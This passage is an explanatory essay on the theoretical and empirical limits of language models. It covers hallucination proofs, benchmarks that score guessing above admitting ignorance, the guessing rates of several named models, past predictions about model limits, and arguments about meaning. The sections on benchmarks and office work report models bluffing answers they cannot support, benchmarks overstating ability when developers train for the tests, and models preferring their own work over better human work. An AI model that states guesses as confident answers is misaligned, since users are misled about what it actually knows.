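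*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the diagonal argument. Its proof that every model makes infinitely many errors contains an indexing mistake and guarantees only one error per model, but Xu and colleagues' version holds. The paper also gives a more natural example, the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop. If a model that always answers made only finitely many mistakes on this problem, combining it with a list of corrections would solve the problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. Any such model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes.

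A model that may say "I don't know" can avoid stating falsehoods. It could run each program for an hour, answer "it stops" if the program stops, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would never be wrong, though it would leave many questions unanswered. Xu and colleagues formally define a hallucination as any output other than the correct answer, but they acknowledge in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about the ground truth from outside its training examples, such as from a database. A database would not solve the halting problem, since none contains the answer for every program, but people can't solve it either.

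### Birthdays that appear only once

The diagonal argument gives no error rate for ordinary questions. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala tried to supply one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They noted that any model that gives every string some probability can produce a falsehood, so the interesting question is how often it does. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to cover prompts and "I don't know" answers.

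Suppose a model's training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all correct, and 20% of them are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. If we hide one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data do not give that person's birthday. We should therefore expect about 20% of new statements from the same sources to be about people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed. The model could memorise the birthdays that appear once, but they matter because they indicate how many others it has never seen.

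For a person whose birthday is missing, the model has no reason to prefer one date to another, so a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. If the model has memorised everything else and always answers, its error rate is

0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%

Kalai and colleagues prove that with this much data, a model that meets a condition called calibration cannot have an error rate much below 18%, and that some calibrated model achieves about 20%. With only 100,000 statements, the theorem gives no lower bound because its allowance for chance is too large.

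The proof compares writing with recognising. Imagine a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, and use the model to sort them by calling a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. A model can sort a statement wrongly in two ways, and both lead to errors when it writes. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a high probability and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects true statements, it gives them less probability than they have in the training text. A calibrated model has to put the missing probability on other statements below the cut-off, and when possible errors greatly outnumber valid statements, nearly all of it goes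 to errors. For unknown birthdays, sorting is no better than a coin toss, so the right side of the formula is close to 1.

This proof assumes that the model is calibrated, but not that it is a transformer or predicts one word at a time. Calibration here means that the statements to which a model assigns high probability have the same total probability in its output as in the training text. Pretraining encourages this because a model whose total was too high or too low could reduce its prediction error by scaling those probabilities down or up. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

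A model that said "I don't know" about every birthday missing from its training data would avoid these errors, but it would no longer be calibrated, because the training text usually gives a date. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". The bound therefore results from the pretraining objective, but post-training can remove it.

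The bound also assumes that the facts have no pattern. If people called Noel are often born in December, a model can guess their birthdays better than chance. Grammar is full of patterns, which is why models rarely make grammatical mistakes, even in new sentences. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original 2023 bound becomes vacuous once the training data are large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one makes a further assumption about how probable the facts are.

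Looking up a missing birthday puts it in the prompt, where the model only has to read it. The model then depends on its source being right, as a person would. Search helps less with other errors, such as miscounting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models receive tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

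### Covering a whole language without errors

Another group of proofs concerns generating sentences of a language after seeing only examples of it. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced this setting in 2024 as "language generation in the limit". A language here is any infinite set of valid strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English or all the true statements about some subject. An opponent secretly chooses one language from an infinite list of candidates and reveals its sentences one at a time, eventually including every sentence. After each one, the learner must produce a new sentence that belongs to the language. The learner succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

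According to *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main result is that a learner can in general succeed at this, even when it could never work out which language the opponent chose. But it may succeed by producing only a small, safe part of the language.

Suppose every candidate language contains all strings of a's: "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. Some candidates also allow strings of b's up to a maximum length, which differs from one to another, and one candidate allows b's of any length. The longest string of b's the learner has seen has seven letters. A cautious learner can write ever longer strings of a's without making a mistake, but it will never produce a new string of b's. A bolder learner can write eight b's, which is an error if the maximum is seven. More examples don't remove this risk, because if a string of eight b's appears, the learner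 still can't tell whether nine are allowed.

Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas showed that this problem is widespread. As Kalai and colleagues summarize the result, for many classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The second failure is called mode collapse, and the sameness of machine-written stories is a milder form of it. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes the two extremes. A program that may output any string covers the whole language but does nothing to prevent errors, while one that repeats its training examples avoids errors but adds nothing new.

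The breadth a learner gains by accepting some errors depends on the collection of candidate languages. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections, no amount of error increases breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* adds the requirement that the learner produce the more important strings promptly. Under this requirement, learners that make no errors do badly, but learners allowed occasional errors can guarantee both reasonable coverage and a low error rate.

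The trade-off assumes that the learner sees only valid examples and that nobody corrects it. If someone told the bold learner that eight b's was wrong, it would know that the maximum was seven. Post-training supplies such corrections, and a model that can look up whether a statement is true isn't limited to valid examples either. Saying "I don't know" works like the cautious strategy, avoiding errors by leaving part of the language uncovered. This matters little in conversation, because no person produces every true sentence, and a speaker can be informative without doing so.

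### Why tests reward guessing

Language models could avoid many falsehoods by admitting ignorance, but they often don't. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test the models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores more on average than admitting ignorance.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. One leaves the other 40 blank and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 more right and 30 wrong, and scores about 70, because wrong answers and blanks both score zero. Developers who compare versions of a model by such scores will tend to choose the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit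 at most. They compare models to students who bluff in exams, though students also learn outside school that bluffing can be embarrassing.

Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to set a matching penalty. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects to gain

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

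This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is one point for a threshold of 50% and nine points for a threshold of 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the major benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence if all the other benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

### How often current models guess

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describe a test that does penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a 50% threshold. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate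 than to answer correctly when the test launched in November 2025.

The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer, not the share of all its answers that are false. The October and November 2026 results below come from that page, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). An asterisk marks approximate figures calculated from the others.

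| | Correct | Wrong | Guessing rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12%* | 57%* | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | second-highest | – | 59% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65%* | 17%* | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4–5%* | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2%* | 4% | 46 |

A spread from 4% to 59% is hard to explain by a limit that all language models share. If their design or pretraining forced them to guess whenever they lacked an answer, Argon could not have refrained 96% of the time. The rate can also change within a single model, and Carbon's is 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September 2026 that, on an older set of questions, OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without reducing accuracy. Frequent guessing is therefore a weakness that language models need not have, and it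 probably depends mostly on post-training.

None of these models has stopped stating falsehoods entirely, and saying "I don't know" may not be enough to achieve that. A model has to recognise that it doesn't know, which is difficult if its training text repeated a mistake many times. It may then state the mistake with confidence. People also state their false beliefs with confidence, so requiring a model never to state a falsehood would hold it to a stricter standard than we apply to people.

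A low guessing rate also doesn't mean that a model answers more questions correctly. Fable 5.2 gave the most correct answers of any model but guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the older questions, Argon guessed less often than GPT-6 Astra (15% against 51%) but got fewer answers right (50% against 63%). Their overall scores were nearly equal, at 42 and 43. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a guessing rate of 0%, and the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

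The rates also cover different questions for each model, because they exclude the questions that the model answered correctly. A model that knows more is left with harder questions, on which a guess is less likely to be correct.

Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher than Argon. With the nine-point penalty for a 90% threshold, the same answers would give Argon about 29 and Opus 5.5 about −91. However, Opus 5.5 might guess less if the instructions stated the penalty.

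## How have predicted limits fared as models improved?

Since 2020, several researchers have predicted that particular failures of language models would last, however large the models became. Some named a sentence or task that would show the failure, so anyone can try it on a later model. Most of the predictions came with a reason why more text or a bigger network would not help, so the results are also evidence about those reasons.

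### A bear and a sum

Bender and Koller, who devised the octopus argument, added two small trials of GPT-2 to their 2020 paper. In the prompt for one, a character called Robinson is running from a bear with only some sticks and asks a survivalist for advice. They printed the first five continuations GPT-2 produced. One began "Take one stick and punch the bear, and then run faster to the store." Another recommended strapping the sticks to your chest. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities people mention alongside bears and sticks, but not what the prompt meant.

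Today's chatbots answer with ordinary safety advice, such as backing away slowly, looking as large as possible, and using the sticks only if the bear attacks. This is not impressive in itself, since many websites give the same advice, but the dispute was about whether a system could get useful advice from text at all.

The other trial used the prompt "Three plus five equals". GPT-2's continuations included seven, six, ten and five. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. They reasoned that arithmetic requires connecting words to something outside language. This is the clearest of the predictions because it covers every model of that kind and the problem has one right answer.

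OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, before the conference at which Bender and Koller presented their paper. GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text, and it could add small numbers. *Imitating Imitation* replies to a 2020 paper in which Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti dismissed GPT-3's mathematics. It notes that the model's accuracy dropped to 25% on four-digit sums and 10% on five-digit ones.

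The drop gives Bender and Koller some support, because someone who had fully learned to carry digits would not do so much worse on longer numbers. But GPT-3 also had to write the answer from left to right. The leftmost digit can depend on carries from every column to its right, so GPT-3 had to work out the whole sum before writing anything, which people also find hard without paper. Models that write out the columns first don't have this problem.

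### Juice, doors and a bathing suit

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a set of failures by GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They argued that more data produces more fluent text but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". In their best-known example, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice and drink it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In other stories GPT-3 completed, a door is sawed in half to get a dining table through a narrow doorway, and a lawyer with stained trousers goes to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis said GPT-3 made these errors because it learns how words relate to other words and never infers anything about the world.

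Chatbots from GPT-4 onwards handle such situations easily. GPT-3 was also better than the article suggested. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests, with 71 counted as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard. They first tried them on a game powered by a version of GPT-3 and dropped those it answered reasonably, keeping no record of them. They therefore call the totals "essentially meaningless".

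GPT-3 ran most prompts twice, once always choosing the most probable token and once with some randomness. For at least two of the six failures in the article, the other run succeeded. In one, the run with randomness produced a continuation in which the dining table is taken apart. In another prompt, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea. The continuation in the article switched to the subject of the Cremation Association of North America. In the other run, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass.

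One bad continuation therefore can't show that a model lacks an ability, and one good continuation could be luck. Marcus and Davis replied to the first point that a user can't know in advance which wording will work, even though GPT-3 correctly chose "safe" when they asked it to choose whether the juice was dangerous or safe. This complaint about reliability has held up better than their examples. Some of the strongest models of late 2026 still guess at more than half of the factual questions they can't answer correctly.

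Marcus had earlier published a similar set of failures by GPT-2. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that GPT-3 did well on every prompt retried from that set. But when Marcus and Davis reran a question about where your clothes are if you left them at the dry cleaner's, GPT-3 replied, "I have a lot of clothes."

### An object on a table

In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this", he said.

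GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered such questions correctly. It had also trained on images, so its answers alone do not refute a claim about text. But GPT-3, which had trained only on text, already answered some questions about stacked objects correctly in 2020. In one of Marcus and Davis's tests, the flour you need is at the bottom of a sack under several layers of potatoes, and GPT-3 wrote that you have to take the potatoes out.

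LeCun was probably right that few people ever write down that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. But many passages depend on this rule. Waiters carry trays of drinks, children pull sledges loaded with firewood, and someone bumps a table and spills the soup. A model that gets better at predicting such passages can learn the rule without seeing it stated.

The example only illustrated LeCun's wider view, which he still holds. In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview in *Dædalus*, LeCun (2026) says he was surprised that simple prediction works so well for text. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as saying that "just scaling up LLMs" will not lead to human-level AI. According to Brown University (2026), he considers the approach essentially a dead end and wants systems that learn from video, audio and other data to predict the results of their actions.

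The failed example doesn't refute this view, because a system could know what happens to a cup on a pushed table and still be bad at planning in the physical world. Success by current systems wouldn't refute it either, because developers now add post-training, images and tools as well as scaling up. LeCun's claim is about general intelligence, and a system could fall short of that and still write anything a person can.

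### Explanation

In March 2023 Noam Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull argued in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but not explain. "The apple falls" is a description. An explanation adds that any such object would fall because of gravity, so it has to cover what could and could not happen as well as what does.

Chomsky and his co-authors complained that language models fail to "explain the rules of English syntax" (quoted in Borchmann 2025, *Language Models Model Language*). For this reason, they wrote, a model may take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, when it actually means that nobody can reason with him.

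ChatGPT interpreted the sentence correctly when people tried it. Current models can also state the rule behind it, that the missing object of the final "to" is John. But textbooks discuss this sentence, so a model could have memorized the explanation. The linguistics olympiad is a better test, because the jury awarded points for explaining the rules of languages the models had barely seen. Claude earned a gold-medal score, although its explanations were less unified than the students'.

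The claim was therefore wrong as a prediction about text. Chomsky and his co-authors could reply that a paragraph in the form of an explanation isn't one unless its writer understands it, but that reply is about the model's understanding rather than the text it produces.

Borchmann objects to the demand itself. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that linguists should test an analysis by using it to build the thing analysed, as chemists confirm the composition of water by making it from hydrogen and oxygen. By this standard, language models have succeeded where abstract theories of grammar have not, because the models produce fluent language. This is a good argument that a system can produce language without following Chomsky's theory, but it doesn't show that models can explain language, since most people speak fluently without being able to explain their grammar.

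### Open conversation

The broadest prediction comes from the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in 2022 with a second edition in 2025, they argue that no machine of any size can master open conversation. In outline, the argument is:

1. A computer can only do what someone, or some training procedure, has captured in a mathematical model.
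2. Such models work well for systems like the planets, whose parts and forces stay the same.
3. Human minds and conversations are complex systems. New elements keep appearing in them, and what happens next depends on the whole history and setting.
4. Past data from such a system are not a representative sample of its future, so no training procedure can derive an adequate model from them.
5. No machine can therefore converse as people do.

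The fourth step is plausible if an adequate model must predict what people will say, but conversation doesn't require that. Most people can reply to a friend's remark that they couldn't have predicted, because many replies would be acceptable. A chatbot also receives the conversation so far as part of its input, so its reply can depend on that history. And people, like chatbots, learn to converse from a limited sample of past conversations, so Landgrebe and Smith need a further argument that people can cope in some way that no computer could. They do argue that minds are not computers, but that claim is as disputed as their conclusion.

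The fifteen-minute Turing tests are some evidence against the conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that twenty-two typed messages are a small part of what people do in conversation, which can continue for years and change what both speakers want. No experiment has tested conversations of that kind. But their argument doesn't predict at what length or on what subject a machine should begin to fail, so no successful test could refute it. Bender and Koller's claim about three plus five was easier to refute because it was more precise.

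### Why models miscounted letters

Several leading models of 2024 answered "two" when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The correct answer is three, which a young child can find by counting the letters. Many people first heard about the weaknesses of chatbots through this question.

The cause is the way models receive text. Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. It might cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", or leave it whole. The number for "berry" doesn't show how the token is spelled. To count the r's with the first split, a model must have learned that "str" contains one, "aw" none and "berry" two. It can learn this only from indirect evidence, such as passages in which someone spells a word out.

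Tokenizers usually give common sequences of letters their own tokens, so rearranging a word's letters can change all of its tokens. Summers-Stay, discussing how GPT-3 managed to unscramble words, pointed out that a normal word takes one or two tokens, while its scrambled version takes perhaps five or six much rarer ones. *GPT-3*, a collection of the model's stories and poems with notes on its errors, reports that this encoding needlessly damaged the model's performance on a variety of tasks.

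Developers use tokens to save computation. An English token averages about four characters, so a model that read single letters would have to process sequences about four times as long.

A model can get around the problem by writing the word with its letters separated. Each letter then gets its own token, so the model can count them one at a time, as DeepSeek-R1 did with "DEEPSEEK". It can also run a line of code. Some experimental models read individual characters or bytes and don't have this problem. The failure therefore comes from a design choice, but training has largely overcome it without changing the design, so it is a contingent weakness.

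The example also shows that how hard people find a task can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Writing a sonnet and counting letters require different information, and the tokenizer had removed the information needed for counting. A model could therefore write a sonnet but fail to count three letters, which made it seem to have no real ability.

### Does human text cap a model at human level?

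A more general argument applies to any prompt. Pretraining rewards a model for matching human text, so even a perfect model would only write as people do. On this view, models can approach human level but never exceed it.

The mathematics of prediction may seem to support this. Borchmann notes that models improve smoothly as their training text increases. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the following formula, known as a scaling law, to the results of training over 400 models:

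L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average prediction error per token, which pretraining reduces. N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the second term is about 0.08 and the third about 0.16, so the predicted error is 1.94. Making both the model and the text ten times larger reduces those terms to about 0.04 and 0.09, and the predicted error to 1.81. Further growth would bring the error closer to 1.69 but never below it.

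E is called the irreducible error, and it exists because people's next words are partly unpredictable, even to a reader who knows everything the earlier text could reveal. For example, no amount of training will let a model reliably predict which name a stranger wrote after "My sister's name is". An error of 1.69 is equivalent to guessing each token from about 5.4 equally likely options.

E limits how well a model can predict text, but not how well it can write. A model can't be sure which name comes next in the sentence about the sister, but any common name would complete it equally well. A model that reached E would give every continuation exactly the probability it has in human text, so a reader could not tell the model's writing from human writing. E therefore gives no reason to expect models to write worse than people. It also doesn't rule out their writing better, which depends on what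 else their training rewards and on how a program chooses among their predictions.

Combining many writers is one way a model can surpass each of them. The simplest benefit is breadth, since no lawyer also knows all the medicine and chemistry in a model's training text. Combining writers can also cancel out mistakes. Suppose 101 people answer a series of yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. A model that has learned how often people give each answer will match the majority if it always gives the more common answer, but it will do no better than one person if it picks answers at random in those proportions.

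Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a chess model can outplay the people whose games it learned from. They trained a model on games by players rated up to 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when it stuck to its most probable moves. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to less variety in the games. The method depends on people making different mistakes, because if most writers share a misconception, the most common answer is wrong.

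Predicting a text can also take more skill than writing it did. Someone who writes down the product of two long numbers may have used a calculator, and a scientist who reports a result had to run the experiment. To predict these passages well, a model has to work out or estimate what the writer got from a calculator or an experiment. So the training objective still rewards improvement after a model matches the writer's own abilities.

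Post-training on checkable problems does not rely on imitation. A model tries a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. A model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 5,000. Training on the successes makes similar solutions more common, and the model can move on to harder problems. The solutions need not appear anywhere in human writing, because the program only has to recognise a correct one.

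This method works best where results can be checked reliably and easily, as with computer programs and formal proofs. No program can check whether a short story is good, so developers have to use ratings by people or other models. Those ratings reward what the raters like and can make stories more alike. So if a model surpasses people at mathematics, that is weak evidence that the same method would produce a better novelist.

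### A proof, a set of games and office work

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model could not have copied the answer from its training text, because nobody had found it in 80 years. One such result is enough to refute the claim that a system that begins by imitating human text can never go beyond what people have written.

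ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzles that tests how well a system copes with the unfamiliar. Each puzzle is a small interactive game without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup by November, and that it solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a score near zero can quickly become out of date. The games involve little language, so they are evidence about learning in general.

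Ordinary office work has been harder. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In hand grading, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

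Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* why benchmarks can overstate models' abilities. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically for the tests. Epoch's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, require a worker to gather context and use several tools. Strength in one area also doesn't reliably predict strength in another. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but scored below Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index.

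Epoch's results are good evidence that current models can't do everything a skilled person can do with text, but weaker evidence of a principled limit. The human baseline is specialists who know their organisation well, and a system can use language competently without meeting their standard. The grading also hides progress, because it counts a task as failed unless the work fully meets that standard. In the October round, the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. If the tasks and grading were the same in November, Fable 5.2 improved on that by about 17 points within weeks, while GPT-6.2 Astra did not improve.

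### From fallen predictions to "no ceiling"

Each failed prediction refutes the argument behind it, at least in the form originally given. For example, GPT-3 learned to add three and five from text alone, which refutes the claim that no model could. But the failure of several such arguments is not enough to show that language models have no limits.

The predictions that are easiest to check also tend to be the most likely to fail. Critics usually find their examples by trying prompts on the best model of the day and keeping its mistakes, as Marcus and Davis did. These prompts are often only slightly too hard for that model, so they are the ones the next model is most likely to get right. Defenders of language models also choose their examples selectively, because a confident prediction that failed within a year makes a better story than one that held. The theorems about what a single forward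 pass can compute still hold, for example, but nobody mentions them when listing embarrassing predictions.

Five failed predictions would be a small sample even without this selection. If 45% of all predicted limits were real, five predictions chosen at random would still all turn out false about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The record is therefore consistent with a substantial minority of proposed limits being real.

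Developers can also train a model on failures that critics have published. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (March 2022) described asking GPT-3 to explain a meaningless correlation between Donald Trump's tweets and the North Korean economy. GPT-3 had earlier given a different absurd explanation each time, but now it always gave the same sensible reply, that there was no known reason. The post also described retrying one of Marcus and Davis's prompts, and raised the possibility that people were repairing known failures. By then OpenAI had begun to train GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, which could improve its answers generally as well as fix particular ones.

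Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical position that makes this suspicion important. On this view, models do well on inputs close to their training examples (interpolation) and become unreliable on inputs further away (extrapolation). Training a model on a published failure would then add that prompt to its training examples but do little to widen the range of inputs it handles reliably.

Repairs of this kind can't explain all of the models' successes. OpenAI had described GPT-3 before Bender and Koller's prediction was widely known, so nobody had trained it to do sums in order to disprove that prediction. The olympiad problems were secret, and no one could train a model on the solution to Erdős's problem before it existed. It is more reasonable to suspect repairs in the case of famous prompts, such as the one about strawberries, because developers had an obvious reason to fix them.

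Finding no limit is also evidence only about the range tested. Researchers have tested conversations of about fifteen minutes, literary passages of a few hundred words, and sentences with up to six levels of nesting. These tests would not have revealed a limit that appears only in a year-long correspondence or a 900-page novel.

Sceptics can't rely on this point forever, because some longer or harder task will always remain untested. A new prediction deserves attention if it names the system and the task and gives a reason that didn't apply to the failed predictions. The argument about seat-swapping stories meets this standard, although it covers only models that answer without writing out steps and assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

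## Does competent text make a model a linguistic agent?

Suppose someone asks Claude for the capital of Spain and it replies, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." We could make three claims about this reply: that the text is competent; that it means something, and so can be true; and that Claude itself has said something, as a person giving the same answer would. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, use this example to separate the last two claims. The sentence could be true even if Claude meant nothing by it.

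Behavioural tests can show that a model's text is competent, but they can't settle on their own whether the text means anything or whether the model is a linguistic agent. Philosophers who agree that the text is competent still disagree about whether it means anything. An argument against meaning or agency bears on what models can write only if it implies that their text will differ in some way from a person's.

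### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that could converse sensibly without any intelligence. Its builders store every possible conversation, up to a certain length, in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its replies as well as on what the replies are.

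Millière and Buckner bring up Blockhead because many people suspect that language models just repeat their training text. But models also write sentences that aren't in that text, so they can't be looking up all their replies there. New sentences alone would not rule out a list like Blockhead's, which includes conversations nobody has ever had, but no model has room for such a list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token messages. Even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁷⁰ would remain, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

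A model can't store all the text it learned from. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights could memorise about 32 gigabytes, while 15 trillion tokens of English take up about 60 terabytes. Compression would narrow this gap but not close it. The model therefore has to compute most of its replies from patterns it has learned.

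This doesn't prove that models are intelligent, since a program can also compute replies in shallow ways. The Blockhead example is a reason not to infer a mind from good conversation. It doesn't show a limit on how well a program can converse, because a real Blockhead would reply perfectly well until it reached the end of its stored conversations.

### Does meaning need intentions?

Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute about meaning as three claims that can't all be true: that chatbots' output is meaningful, that meaningful output requires an intention to communicate, and that chatbots have no such intentions.

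Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the output of large language models is meaningful, though they agree that it is fluent and informative. In one of their examples, Sita sees a baseball bat in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else assumes that she means the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, so her intention must help to determine what "bat" means.

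They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety the sentence belongs to. The intention can be unconscious, as long as Sita's thought about the animal causes her to say "bat".

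Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have such intentions, partly on the grounds that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the baseball bat. This is true only of the numbers the model starts with. After attention, they differ between a sentence about caves and one about baseball. Their better argument is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, not for conveying anything about bats. But this argument has a similar problem to the redescription fallacy, because the training objective doesn't fully describe what the trained model does.

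They use what they call ersatz meaning to explain why chatbots are useful. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence, you could read it as if a person had written it. In the same way, a reader who asks a chatbot about flying mammals will take "bat" in its answer to mean the animal, since only that meaning makes the answer relevant.

On their argument, a model's text would be the same whether or not the model meant anything by it. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its writings had the same statistical patterns as ours, they say, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights and give the same outputs. If meaning makes no difference to the output, a model that lacks it is not limited in what it can write. Bender and Koller, by contrast, expected their octopus to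 fail when someone needed advice about a bear.

### Words with a history

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words can refer to things because of where the words came from. In their example, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell it, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano before, and the proof was actually Gödel's. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, so she is referring to him. Her use of the name goes back through the website and earlier writers to people who knew him. A model's training text contains the name with the same history, so Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's use of it refers to him too.

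Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor, so borrowing a reference seems to require an intention to keep it. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a very slight intention may be necessary, but see no clear argument that models can't have one. Others drop the requirement. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build it to continue existing patterns of use, and Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough.

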